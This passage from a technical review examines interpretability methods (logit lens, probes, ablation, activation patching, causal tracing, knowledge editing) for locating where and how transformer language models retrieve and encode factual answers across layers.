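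The prompt could also explain a contrast between results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Gao tested Qwen2.5-7B on 1,200 MMLU questions and placed 98.2% of the answers in the "final / never" group. Gupta and colleagues gave Pythia-6.9B four worked examples before each question and tracked the letters A, B, C and D across the layers. All four letters generally rose to the top ranks in the first half of the network, and the remaining layers mostly changed their order. By a top-ten rule, the correct letter had emerged by the halfway point, along with the three wrong ones. On sentiment questions with four examples, "positive" and "negative" also rose early, although Pythia-6.9B is one of the models that Gao had to exclude from the sentiment control.

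Gupta and colleagues confirmed the pattern without a lens by using activation patching, which copies an internal vector from one run into another. They took the vector from a sentiment question and inserted it at the same layer while the model was answering an MMLU question. The model still answered with a letter when they patched an early layer, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they patched a later one. By the later layer, the vector therefore determined which set of options the model chose from.

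*The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) uses a measure better suited to multiple-choice questions. The measure ranks only the four option tokens against one another, so an answer no longer counts as missing just because an unrelated word scores higher. At each layer, the share of questions in which the correct option ranks first can be compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

### Rescaling the final normalisation

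Gao also tested whether the final normalisation causes answers to appear late. Removing it from Qwen2.5-7B left the mean emergence layer at 27.30 and the "final / never" share at 85.9%. Gao takes this as strong evidence that late appearance is a property of the residual stream itself.

The result may follow from arithmetic alone. The normalisation divides the vector by its size and multiplies each number by a learned weight. Researchers often fold these weights into the unembedding matrix before an experiment, as *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2024) did. Removing the normalisation then removes only the division. This multiplies every logit at a given layer by the same positive number, so no token's rank can change.

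It is harder to explain what happened when Gao multiplied the normalisation's output by a constant *c*. Values of 0.5 and 0.8 changed nothing, but 1.2 raised the share to 87.6% and 1.5 raised it to 95.7%. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write the logits of such models as the normalised vector times the unembedding matrix, with nothing added. The constant therefore carries straight through:

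$$z' = \left(c \cdot \mathrm{Norm}(x)\right) W_U = c\,z$$

If " Paris" has a logit of 6 and " the" has 5, multiplying both by 1.5 gives 9 and 7.5, so " Paris" still comes first. The share should therefore have stayed at 85.9% for every positive *c*. A fixed bias added after the multiplication could change the order, but then reducing the scale should also have changed the share. One possible cause is that Gao ran the models with 16-bit numbers, which cannot represent very large values. This would affect only the larger scales. This explanation is a guess, but some such numerical fault seems more likely than Gao's interpretation that the normalisation amplifies crystallisation.

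Multiple-choice accuracy is different because rescaling can change it. Rescaling with *c* = 1.2 raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 21.8% to 24.4%, or 21 more correct answers out of 817. Rescaling makes each token's probability distribution more or less peaked. A complete answer's probability is the product of several token probabilities, so the ranking of two answers can change even if the ranking of tokens at every position stays the same. The gain in accuracy is therefore not evidence about when answers appear.

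Gao also proposes that the "final / never" share predicts which method will best make a model more truthful. CAA adds a direction associated with truthful answers to the model's activations, while DoLa contrasts the logits of an early layer with those of the last. CAA worked better on Llama and Mistral, and DoLa did better on Qwen, although the difference on Qwen wasn't statistically significant. Gao proposes a threshold at a share of about 80% and calls the trend across the three models monotonic, but as the share rose, CAA's lead grew from 20.9 points on Mistral to 31.6 on Llama, then became a deficit of 9.9 on Qwen. Three models are also too few to establish a threshold.

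### Counting missing answers separately

In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) distinguished late tokens from missing ones in GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers. Balogh ran the model on 204,800 tokens of Wikipedia text and used a tuned lens to find the first layer at which the actual next word ranked highest.

| When the correct next token first ranked first | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| At the embedding or in layers 1–6 | 19.0% |
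| In layers 7–11 | 24.9% |
| In layer 12, the last | 3.0% |
| Never | 53.0% |

Of the tokens that ever ranked first, only about 6% first did so at the last layer. Applying Gao's rule would combine the last two rows and classify 56% as late.

The 6% figure may not be a good estimate for factual answers in larger models, because Balogh's test included every kind of next token, even commas and words like "the", and GPT-2 Small is a far weaker model than the ones Gao studied. Balogh's test also used a stricter threshold, *k* = 1. But the table shows how much of an apparent "late" group can consist of tokens the model never predicts.

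It also shows that the correct token can reach first place and then lose it. The correct token ranked first at some layer in about 47% of cases but only in 39% at the end, so in about 8% of cases another token overtook it.

Balogh also looked inside the last layer. For "In 1969, astronauts landed on the", the prediction was already "moon" before the last MLP sublayer. One group of neurons in that sublayer then shifted the prediction towards "the", and the remaining neurons brought it back to "moon". Ten of the twelve prompts Balogh examined this way followed the same pattern. A readout partway through the sublayer could therefore make an answer seem to arrive at the very end, even though it was already present before the sublayer.

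### What the later layers do

Gupta and colleagues found that some factual answers appear late even when they are correct. Research on the general role of later layers offers an explanation that doesn't depend on how firmly the fact is stored in the model.

Lad and colleagues studied models from five families, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and proposed that they process text in four overlapping stages. The first layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names. The next layers build features of the text, such as whether "bank" means a riverside or a business. From around the middle, the model turns these features into candidates for the next token, and the final layers suppress unlikely candidates.

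In the middle layers, a probe was best at telling which sense of a word was in use, but the logit lens still gave a very uncertain prediction of the next token. Neurons that strongly promote particular tokens began to appear around the midpoint and were most common at about 85% of the depth. Near the end, neurons that suppress tokens outnumbered them. On this account, a content word would tend to become readable in the second half of the network, however well the model had learned it. But the stages are averages with approximate boundaries, and Lad and colleagues note that individual tokens may be processed differently.

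Csordás and colleagues found a similar change near the middle of Llama-3.1-70B, testing it mostly on ten maths problems. Skipping a layer in the second half affected the prediction of the current token but had little effect on later tokens. Around the same depth, the logit lens's top five tokens began to overlap much more with the model's final top five. They conclude that the second half mainly refines the current prediction, using information already in the residual stream. Lincroft and colleagues point out that information the model uses later may not appear as a top-ranked token, so a low rank in the first half isn't good evidence that the information is missing.

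Gupta and colleagues argue, roughly, that harder questions need more layers. They found that words such as "the" first became the top-ranked token around layer 5 on average, and nouns and verbs closer to layer 20. But for factual answers, they infer difficulty partly from the layer itself, calling the first token of a long answer harder because it appears later. Csordás and colleagues used independent measures of difficulty, such as the number of facts a question requires the model to combine. With 20 examples at each level, they found no shift towards later layers as difficulty increased. The two results are compatible because Csordás and colleagues measured which layers influenced later computation, while Gupta and colleagues measured when a token became readable.

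How much the later layers seem to matter also depends on what the model has to do. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and tested them on MMLU. When they compared the probabilities of the given options, removing layers made little difference except at the earliest layers. When the models had to write out their answers, removing middle and later layers also caused large drops in performance. A model may therefore favour the right option without any particular late layer but still need late layers to write the answer out.

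## Finding which layers produce the answer

A lens shows the layer at which " Paris" becomes readable at the last position, but not which layers produced it. Those layers may come much earlier and act at another token. Researchers look for them with four other methods. A probe tests whether information is present in an activation, and direct logit attribution measures which components push the output towards the answer. Ablation tests whether the output depends on a component. Activation patching tests whether a state carries the information that determines the answer.

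### Probes and direct logit attribution

Suppose a researcher records the vector at the country's token in prompts about 150 countries and trains a probe to name the capital. The probe could succeed on the raw embeddings, before any layer has run, by memorizing that the vector for " France" goes with Paris. Testing it on countries left out of its training would reveal this. Even if the probe passes that test, the model may not use the information.

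Direct logit attribution needs no trained classifier. Because the final vector is a sum, a researcher can split the gap between two logits into one share for each component that added to it. Let *c* be what a component added, $w_{\text{Paris}}$ and $w_{\text{Rome}}$ the two tokens' columns in the unembedding matrix (with the final normalisation's learned weights folded in), and *s* the number by which the normalisation divided the vector. The component's share is

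$$\frac{c \cdot \left(w_{\text{Paris}} - w_{\text{Rome}}\right)}{s}$$

A head that adds 1.8 to the logit of " Paris" and 0.3 to that of " Rome" has a share of 1.5. This share may have nothing to do with the question. *For What Reason?* (2026), a study of how models handle words like "so" and "yet", found that several layers tended to push the output towards "unable" whether or not that was the right answer.

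The method also counts only direct contributions. If an MLP retrieves Paris at the position of " France" and a later head copies it to " is", the method credits only the head. Splitting a head's contribution by the tokens it reads from doesn't fully solve this. In *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), some heads seemed to draw the answer to "Mike Trout plays the sport of" partly from the words after the name. Blocking the earlier of these words from reading the name changed their contribution, because without the block, information about the athlete moves into them before the heads read them.

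### Ablation

Ablation removes a component's output, often by setting it to zero, and measures how far the answer's probability falls. A large fall shows that the model depended on the component for that prompt. It doesn't show that the component stores the fact, since removing a layer that processes grammar could lower the probability just as much.

Zeroing can also put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. Suppose an MLP adds nearly the same large vector for every prompt, plus a small part that depends on the country. Setting its output to zero removes both parts, and the later layers may fail only because the constant part is missing. Replacing the output with its average over many prompts avoids much of this problem. Replacing it with the output from a different prompt, a form of activation patching, also helps. For this reason, *Represented Is Not Computed* (Darade and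 Thorat, 2026) follows up its ablations with patching.

### Activation patching

Activation patching uses two prompts that differ in one detail and have different answers. The researcher runs a source prompt, "The capital of France is", and saves its activations. The researcher then runs the target prompt, "The capital of Italy is", but replaces the activation at one layer and position with the saved one and lets the remaining layers run. If the output moves from " Rome" towards " Paris", the saved activation carried information that affects which answer the model gives.

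To compare patches, let *m* be a measure of the output, such as the logit of " Paris" minus the logit of " Rome". The normalised patching effect is

$$E = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{target}}}{m_{\text{source}} - m_{\text{target}}}$$

It is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if it moves the output all the way to that of the source prompt. In an invented 28-layer model, *m* is 5 for the France prompt and −4 for the Italy prompt. Patching the country token at layer 16 gives an *m* of 2, so the effect is (2 + 4) / (5 + 4), or 0.67. Here are some other patches in the same model:

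| Layer | *m* after patching the country token | Effect | *m* after patching " is" | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.6 | 0.96 | −4.0 | 0.00 |
| 16 | 2.0 | 0.67 | −2.2 | 0.20 |
| 24 | −3.9 | 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.96 |

The size of the effect depends on the measure. If " Paris" and " Rome" were the only tokens in the vocabulary, an *m* of 2 would give " Paris" a probability of 88%, and the effect calculated from probabilities would be 0.88 instead of 0.67.

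The large effect at the country token at layer 4 doesn't show that the model has retrieved Paris by then. Patching that token before the first layer is the same as typing " France" instead of " Italy", so the effect there is always 1. Patching " is" after the last layer replaces the output itself. Between these extremes, patching shows when the deciding information leaves the country token and reaches the last position, but we can't tell from a single patch whether that information encodes "France" or "Paris".

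Lincroft and colleagues took the layer-20 state at "Tower" from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and put it into a prompt about the Colosseum, and the predicted city changed from Rome to Paris. For the state they moved, the logit lens ranked "France" first and "Paris" third.

Causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, is a version of patching that needs only one prompt. The researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, such as "France", so that the model can no longer answer. Then the researcher restores one activation to its original value and measures how much of the answer's probability returns:

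$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(y) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(y)$$

This difference is the indirect effect. If the noise cuts the probability of " Paris" from 90% to 5%, and restoring one state brings it back to 60%, the indirect effect is 55 percentage points.

### The three-step account of factual recall

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, combined ablation with lens readouts to work out how a model completes a prompt like "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". They used about 1,200 prompts for each of two models, the largest GPT-2 and the 28-layer GPT-J, and kept only prompts the model completed correctly. Their account has three steps.

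In the first step, subject enrichment, the early MLPs add many facts about the subject at its last token, regardless of which fact the prompt is about. For "Iron Man", the top tokens at that position in GPT-2's layer 40 included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". Geva and colleagues measured enrichment as the share of the top 50 tokens that appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. This share rose through the layers to nearly half. Zeroing ten consecutive early MLPs cut it by about 88% in GPT-2, while zeroing attention sublayers cut it by less than 30%.

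In the second step, relation propagation, the last position receives information about the kind of answer needed, such as an owner. To find out when this happens, Geva and colleagues blocked the last position's attention to the words outside the subject, over several adjacent layers at a time. The answer's probability fell by 35% to 45% at the most sensitive layers.

The third step is attribute extraction, in which the last position reads the requested fact from the enriched subject. Blocking the last position's attention to the subject cut the answer's probability by up to 60%, and this effect appeared in later layers than the effect of blocking attention to the relation. For 68.2% of prompts, the output of at least one attention sublayer in GPT-2 had the eventual answer as its top token. Blocking attention to the subject lowered this to 30.2%. The answer's average rank at the subject position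 had been about 1,000, so the attention sublayers did more than copy a prominent word.

Enrichment contributed to extraction, which became up to 50% less frequent when Geva and colleagues gave the later attention sublayers the subject's vectors from early layers. Some of the knowledge also seems to be in the attention heads. In 30.2% of GPT-2's extraction events, a head's own weights linked a token of the subject to the answer.

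The account is incomplete. In nearly a third of the prompts, no single attention sublayer favoured the answer above all other tokens, so the model may have assembled it from several weaker contributions. The enrichment measure also relies on the logit lens, so it could miss facts that the early layers have already added.

### Why a fact retrieved early can be readable late

In this account, an emergence layer measured at the last position mostly reflects the third step. Suppose a 48-layer model has added the facts about France to the " France" position by layer 20, and attention carries " Paris" to " is" at layer 32. A lens at " is" can't detect the answer before layer 32 unless another route has already supplied it. A lens at " France" may also miss it, because " Paris" could rank 1,000th there, far outside the top ten. The emergence layer is then recorded as 32, or 67% of the way through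 the model, although the model did much of the retrieval in the first half of its layers.

Geva and colleagues observed this sequence on correct answers, but their account doesn't rule out that weakly known facts appear in even later layers. Testing this would require comparing well-known and little-known facts on the same kind of prompt.

In *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) found a similar handover in three newer models, including Llama 3.1 8B. The models had to work out which month comes a given number of months after another. Shifting the vector at the starting month towards a different month affected the answer mainly in the first two thirds of the layers, while shifting the vector at the last token towards a different answer did so mainly in the last third. The task involves calculation as well as recall, so the similarity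 suggests that the handover is a general feature of how these models prepare a prediction.

Wrong answers seem to emerge at similar layers to right ones. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) used the logit lens to track correct and incorrect answers to TruthfulQA questions. The probabilities of both were low through the early layers and then rose sharply, starting at the same layer. Knowing where this rise begins is therefore little help in judging whether an answer is right.

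### What later studies confirmed and revised

In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated the causal tests on 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. In every family, restoring states at the subject's last token had its main effect in early layers, which supports the first step of the account. In GPT and Llama models, the effect came mostly from the MLPs, as Geva and colleagues had found. In Qwen models and the DeepSeek models built on them, early attention sublayers also had a large effect.

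A second test seemed to contradict this. Choe and colleagues restored a state but held one type of sublayer at its corrupted value. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, doing this to the attention layers that had seemed most important reduced the recovery by only 8%, compared with 84% for the MLPs. They think the information took another route around the blocked attention layers.

They then zeroed the outputs of five consecutive layers at a time. Zeroing early attention in Qwen now substantially reduced the number of subject-related words among the top predictions, and they concluded that Qwen models store much of their factual knowledge in early attention. But this test measures related words rather than correct answers, and zeroing five layers at once is drastic. Since the MLPs mattered so much in the second test, it seems safer to say that Qwen uses both attention and MLPs for factual knowledge.

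Ablation can miss heads that matter when the model has more than one route to the answer. Suppose that either of two heads can bring " Paris" to the last position. Removing one changes nothing, so a researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Inserting either head's output from the France prompt into the Italy prompt would show that each can carry the answer. If the model instead needs both heads, inserting one head's output does nothing, but removing either head breaks the answer. Using removal and insertion together detects both arrangements.

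Even then, many layers may produce the answer together. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traced facts in a model that fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. No single MLP in the early layers had an effect above about 0.03, but MLPs 1 to 8 together had an effect of 0.78, which rose to 0.94 with the attention sublayer of layer 0. The subject tokens showed a second peak at layers 18 to 25, but further analysis suggested that these layers only passed on what the early ones had retrieved. A researcher who looked only at the late peak could easily have concluded that the model retrieves the fact there.

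The early region also varies between models. In *Moir* (2026), causal tracing pointed to layers 2 to 8 in Llama-3.1-8B and layers 8 to 14 in OLMo2-7B. Within one model, the region can vary with the prompt. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced rules in GPT-J to layers 2 to 4 when the prompt gave a formula or a description, but to layers 13 to 15 when it gave a specific instance of the rule.

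Rewording a prompt can change the layer at which a trace peaks. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) traced the fact of the Eiffel Tower's location in the largest GPT-2. The trace peaked at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" and layer 20 for a third wording, although the model answered " Paris" each time. The demonstration used only a few chosen prompts, and the peaks stayed in the same broad region, but the differences are still a reason not to assume that the peak layer for one prompt is where the model stores the fact.

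In their other example, "The Space Needle is located in downtown", tracing pointed to layer 18, but " Seattle" was already in the logit lens's top ten at layer 3. Benz and colleagues think the word "downtown" was responsible, because " Seattle" no longer appeared early when they moved "downtown" to the start of the sentence. A top-ten rule would count the answer to the original wording as very early, possibly because of an association between "downtown" and " Seattle".

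### When the methods disagree

An informal 2026 experiment on arithmetic gave three different estimates of the layer where the same answers appeared. A user first applied a tool from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which turns activations into text, to layer 20 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B while the model solved multiplications such as 7 × 24 = 168. For each digit of the answer, the text usually described a different multiplication, but in 90.5% of cases its result had the same digit in the same place. When the user changed that digit in the text, converted the text back into activations and inserted them into the model, the model switched to the new digit only about 5% of the time.

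A researcher on Anthropic's interpretability team then used patching to check by which layer the answer was in place. The researcher recorded the residual stream at the equals sign and the answer's digits over a large set of problems, then patched in three kinds of vector: one from a single problem with a different answer, the average over all problems with that answer, and the average over all problems with a particular digit in a particular place. With all three, the model was very unlikely to give the patched-in answer after a patch at layer 20. That probability rose for patches at layers 22 to 24 and had levelled off by layer 24, where the logit lens output had barely begun to change.

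Patching in an average is more convincing evidence than an ordinary patch. A vector from one problem also contains information about the numbers to be multiplied, so later layers could still be doing the multiplication. An average over many problems with the same digit keeps mainly what those problems have in common. Since the later layers turned this average into the right digit, the answer was probably present by layer 24, in a form that those layers could use but the unembedding couldn't yet convert into the right digit. A researcher using only the logit lens would have placed the answer in the last seventh of the network.

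The user also trained a linear probe at each layer to predict the model's output digit. The probe was right 50.8% of the time at layer 20, but it was about as confident at layer 5. The user doubted that the model had done any real computation by layer 5 and suspected that the probe relied on information that attention had spread from the numbers in the question. The probe found signs of the answer by layer 5, patching indicated that the answer was in place between layers 22 and 24, and the logit lens showed it later still. These gaps may be different for capitals, because recalling a fact is a different task from multiplication.

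Darade and Thorat studied a case where they could be more certain that the model wasn't using what the probe found. They trained small transformers to find one digit of a number written in another base. For the number 255, base 16 and digit position 1, the answer is 15. The textbook method raises the base to the power of the position and divides the number by the result. Probes recovered the results of both steps almost perfectly from the vectors at the token for the digit position, but this doesn't show that the model follows the textbook method.

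Darade and Thorat found by patching that the output positions took only the digit position from that token, although a probe could read the result of the division there. They replaced what the output positions could read from the token with what it would have provided in another problem. When the other problem differed only in its number or its base, the answer never changed. When it differed only in the digit position, the model gave the other problem's answer 99.8% of the time. Probes could recover some of these quantities nearly as well in untrained networks with random weights, so part of the probes' success came from how the network mixes its inputs.

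In one case, *Encoded Early, Used Late* found a gap between the layers where a probe could detect a speaker's expertise and those where patching it had an effect. Okamoto and Sarti had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct play both speakers in 28 conversations about planning research. Each speaker had one of four levels of expertise, from high-school student to professor, but never stated it. A probe identified the partner's level with 79% accuracy at layer 8 of 80, but its accuracy fell to near the 25% expected from guessing by layer 40. Patching had almost no effect at layer 8 and nearly the full effect from layer 40 on. A random change of the same size showed no comparable rise.

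Okamoto and Sarti measured the effect of patching with a second probe at the last layer, rather than by changes in what the model says, even though expertise was barely decodable in the second half of the network. Patches at later layers replaced about a third of the five most likely next tokens, but the patched and unpatched predictions diverged by only around 10⁻⁸. The replaced tokens presumably had almost no probability to begin with. The experiment is good evidence that information readable at layer 8 can fail to reach the end of the network, but much weaker evidence that expertise starts to influence the model's replies past the midpoint.

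### Does editing a fact reveal where it is stored?

In 2023, Hase and colleagues tested whether the best way to change a fact in a model is to edit the weights at the layer where causal tracing locates it, as would be expected if tracing finds where the fact is stored. Benz and colleagues summarise the result as showing that the best layer to edit was largely unrelated to the layer causal tracing had identified. Geva and colleagues took this mismatch as a reason to study how models retrieve facts as well as where they store them.

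Later results are mixed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that the correlation between traced importance and editing success across layers was 0.98 in LLaDA but 0.33 in Dream, where edits also worked well in later layers with low traced importance. Two other ways of locating the fact agreed with tracing in both models, so a fault in tracing is unlikely to explain the difference. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) found that layers and words with larger traced effects also gave better edits.

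*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared editing the traced layers of Gemma 3 with editing its last three layers. Editing the traced layers scored higher on one measure of how well the edit generalised (75.0 against 70.9), but the two were almost equal on another (93.3 and 93.1).

A mismatch doesn't prove that tracing is wrong. The answer depends on a chain of steps, and an edit at any of them can change the output. Storing a new answer in a later layer can override the old one without changing the weights that produced it, so a successful edit doesn't show that the fact was stored in the edited layer.

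In an example from Benz and colleagues, an edited fact appears in earlier layers than the original. The largest GPT-2 completes "Elon Musk was born in" with "South Africa". Under the logit lens, the first related token entered the top ten at layer 39 of 48, and "South" ranked first at layer 42. They then used ROME, a method that rewrites the weights of a single MLP, to change the birthplace to Germany at layer 17. After the edit, "Germany" ranked first from layer 24, which is 15 layers before the first token related to the original answer had entered the top ten. Its early appearance therefore reflects how the edit wrote the fact into the network rather than how well the model had learned it.

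## What makes knowledge deeply encoded

Researchers who call knowledge deep usually mean something other than the layer at which it becomes readable. The phrase "deeply encoded" can have at least four meanings:

- Particular layers store the fact in their weights.
- The model can use the fact across different wordings and tasks.
- The model keeps to the fact under contrary pressure, such as an argument against it.
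- The model's activations contain the fact even when the model doesn't express it.

A fact can meet one of these descriptions without the others. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used persuasive prompts to give Llama 3.3 70B false facts, for example that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The prompted model generally applied these facts in related tasks, like writing code for a smart oven, but often abandoned them when another model argued against them. The facts were only in the prompt, not stored in any layer's weights.

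Below, as before, "deeply encoded" means usable across wordings and tasks.

### One biography or five

How widely a model can use a fact depends heavily on how the training text presents it. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people and trained small transformers from scratch on their biographies, so they knew what text each model was trained on. Each biography used six sentences to give the person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. For example, Anya Briar Forger studied Communications at MIT and worked at Meta Platforms.

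They then fine-tuned each model on questions such as "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?" for half of the people, and tested it on the other half. For the people in the test, the model had seen only biographies, so it had to extract the answers from those.

A model that had read one biography per person, always with the sentences in the same order, answered 9.7% of the questions correctly. With five biographies per person, each with new wording and shuffled sentences, accuracy was 96.6%. The one-biography model had memorised its text almost perfectly, and when it read the biographies again, it predicted the first token of each attribute with over 99% accuracy. A model over five times as large that read each biography 1,350 times also failed on the questions.

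Shuffling the sentences helped more than rewording them. Five reworded biographies in a fixed order gave 41%, while five shuffled copies of the same sentences gave 70%.

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained probes to predict all six attributes in a biography from the last layer's vector just before each attribute. In the one-biography model, a probe for the employer was right only about 2% of the time until the position just before the employer's name, where it was right almost every time. The model could produce "Meta Platforms" after reading Anya's birth date, birth city, university and major in the familiar order, but it hadn't linked the employer to Anya herself. In the model with five varied biographies, probes predicted all six attributes with nearly 100% accuracy before any of them appeared in the text.

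The birth date fits this explanation. It always came directly after the name in the single biographies, and it was the only attribute the one-biography model could often recall when asked (33% of the time).

"Early" in this experiment means early in the text. The probes all read the last layer, so they can't show at which layer an attribute became readable. But the result fits the three-step account of factual recall, in which later layers read the requested fact from the vectors at the subject's name. If a model can't get from the name to the employer, those layers have little to read when a question mentions only the name.

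A fact can become usable even if the model has read only one version of it. Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people to the training text, each with five varied biographies. Accuracy for the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their own biographies hadn't changed. Adding ordinary text from Wikipedia and books instead didn't have this effect. The model had apparently learned from the new biographies to link attributes to names, and it did the same for the original people. So a real model's knowledge of an obscure fact isn't necessarily narrow just because its training data stated the fact in only one way.

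### Stating a fact and applying it

Variety also matters when a model learns something new after its main training. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught Qwen3 models invented facts, for example that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10°C. In one condition, the model trained repeatedly on the same sentence in two fixed formats. In the other, it trained on 24 different examples per fact, including rewordings, questions with answers, consequences and contrasts with common knowledge.

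Another model graded the answers in two ways. Strict grading accepts only the requested conclusion, while lenient grading also accepts an answer that only states the relevant fact. One question was whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. The answer "Zorvathine melts below −10°C" passes lenient grading but not strict grading, which requires the answer that the vessel would melt.

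Lenient accuracy minus strict accuracy is the share of questions on which the model states the fact but fails to use it. This gap was 26 to 28 percentage points after training on repeated statements and 3 to 4 after training on varied examples. The pattern was the same for models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. For the smaller model, it was also the same whether training changed all of the weights or only a small set of added ones.

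The varied examples included worked consequences, so the model might have just practised the kind of reasoning used in the test. O'Neill and colleagues checked this by training on 24 varied prompts that only asked the model to recall or restate the fact. The gap still fell from 27.4 to 5.4 points, so most of the benefit came from variety in how the training stated the fact.

They also trained eight times as long on the repeated sentence. Accuracy stayed high on reworded questions about the fact but didn't consistently improve on questions that required applying the fact or combining it with other knowledge. Answering reworded questions is therefore only part of wide usability, and probably the easier part. A model can answer a reworded question about Zorvathine and still be unable to say what would happen to the vessel.

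Wide usability doesn't protect a fact from later training either. O'Neill and colleagues taught a model one fact and then ten more, using repeated statements or varied examples for each stage. The numbers are strict accuracy on the original fact at the end:

| Training for the original fact | Later facts: repeated statements | Later facts: varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
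| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Training the model on varied examples of the ten later facts helped it retain the original fact, but using varied examples of the original fact had no clear effect. Part of the benefit may come from smaller changes to the weights, since repeating one sentence changes them more than training for the same number of steps on varied examples. O'Neill and colleagues didn't control for this.

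### Writing facts into early or late layers

None of these experiments varied the layer that stores a fact. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) did so in *LSTMem* while designing a memory system for language models. They divided the 24 layers of Qwen3.5-2B into three bands of eight and wrote the same facts into each band in separate runs. They used LoRA, which trains small matrices that modify the existing weights, and gave each band the same number of trainable values. The facts were 19,086 question-answer pairs from the ZsRE dataset. The model learned them one after another, starting afresh every 512 facts.

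Right after writing each fact, Shi and colleagues tested it with the original question and with a rephrased one. They also tested an unrelated fact to see whether the edit had damaged it.

| Edited layers | Original question | Rephrased question | Drop in points | Unrelated fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 56.89% | 51.57% | 5.32 | 94.40% |
| 9–16 | 63.15% | 60.06% | 3.09 | 92.70% |
| 17–24 | 64.81% | 63.64% | 1.17 | 74.60% |

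Compared with the first band, the middle band raised recall by 6.26 points on the original question and by 8.49 on the rephrased one. Moving from the middle to the last band added only 1.66 and 3.58 points. It also lowered accuracy on unrelated facts by 18.10 points, even though the training included a term to protect those same facts.

The last band lost the least accuracy when the question changed, about 2% of its original score compared with 9% for the first band. If storing a fact late made it narrow, the last band should have lost the most. Shi and colleagues didn't measure emergence layers, but editing layers 17 to 24 leaves the residual stream unchanged through layer 16, so an answer that the model produces only because of the edit can't begin to emerge until the last third of the network.

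The late edits may have survived rephrasing because an edit near the output could raise the new answer's logit for almost any question. The damage to unrelated facts fits this explanation, although the scores don't show whether the new answer replaced the correct ones. If the explanation is right, the late edits were a poor way to store knowledge because they applied too broadly.

The scoring makes the rephrased question somewhat easier than a real conversation would. The test supplies the correct answer up to each token and checks whether the model ranks the next correct token first, so a mistake on the first token doesn't affect the later ones. The experiment covers only one small model, in which three quarters of the layers use a form of attention that takes less compute, and the edits changed only the attention weights. Facts written in eight training steps may behave differently from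 facts learned over months of pretraining. The result is good evidence that late storage needn't make knowledge narrow, but it doesn't show how well answers that naturally appear late survive rewording.

### Early but narrow: memorised idioms

The last word of an idiom can become readable fairly early, although the knowledge behind it is narrow. In *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms*, Haviv, Cohen and colleagues (2022) collected 814 English idioms and gave models all but the last word of each, as in "make a mountain out of a". A model that continues with "molehill" has almost certainly memorised the phrase, since the individual words don't suggest that ending.

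Haviv and colleagues excluded idioms shorter than four words, because "break a" could end in many ways besides "leg". They also excluded idioms whose last word was close in meaning to an earlier one, or could be predicted from a fragment of the prompt by at least three of four test models. The remaining endings generally depend on the exact words before them. For example, someone who rewords "make a mountain out of a" as "turn a small hill into a" can no longer expect the ending "molehill".

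Haviv and colleagues applied a logit lens to the idioms that each model completed correctly, 392 of them in the 36-layer version of GPT-2. On average, the ending started at around rank 3,000 and climbed close to the top by layer 20, 56% of the way through. Its probability was still below 0.1 at that layer, then rose above 0.6 by the last. They call the first phase candidate promotion and the second confidence boosting. For idioms the model got wrong and for ordinary Wikipedia text, the phases were less distinct, and the final probability was only about 0.2.

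They tested the phases by removing most of the MLPs' contributions in up to three consecutive layers of a 24-layer GPT-2. Removing them from early layers often changed the ending, but this effect fell steeply over the first ten layers. Removing them from the upper layers rarely changed the ending, although it could lower the model's confidence. The early layers therefore contributed much to selecting the memorised word.

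A lens study could classify many of these endings as early, but their appearance shows only that the model recognised a familiar string of words. Haviv and colleagues found the same two phases when they repeated the analysis on 786 facts that the 24-layer model completed correctly. Unlike these endings, facts can usually be expressed in many ways, so we can't tell from the shape of the curve whether the knowledge is narrow or wide.

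A model that can complete an idiom only in its exact wording may still know what the idiom means. *Memorization or Reasoning?* (2025) tested idioms in several languages and found that models understood the ones they had memorised notably better. The benefit was smaller for the stronger models GPT-4o and DeepSeek-v3, and some models did well even on Chinese idioms they hadn't memorised. Memorisation itself may not be the cause, because common idioms are probably also explained more often in the training text. Either way, memorising a phrase word for word doesn't prevent a model from using its meaning elsewhere.

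### Answers a model holds but doesn't give

A model can also contain information about the right answer and almost never produce it. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured this by asking how well different scores separate right answers from wrong ones. For one question, they take every pair of a correct and an incorrect answer and calculate

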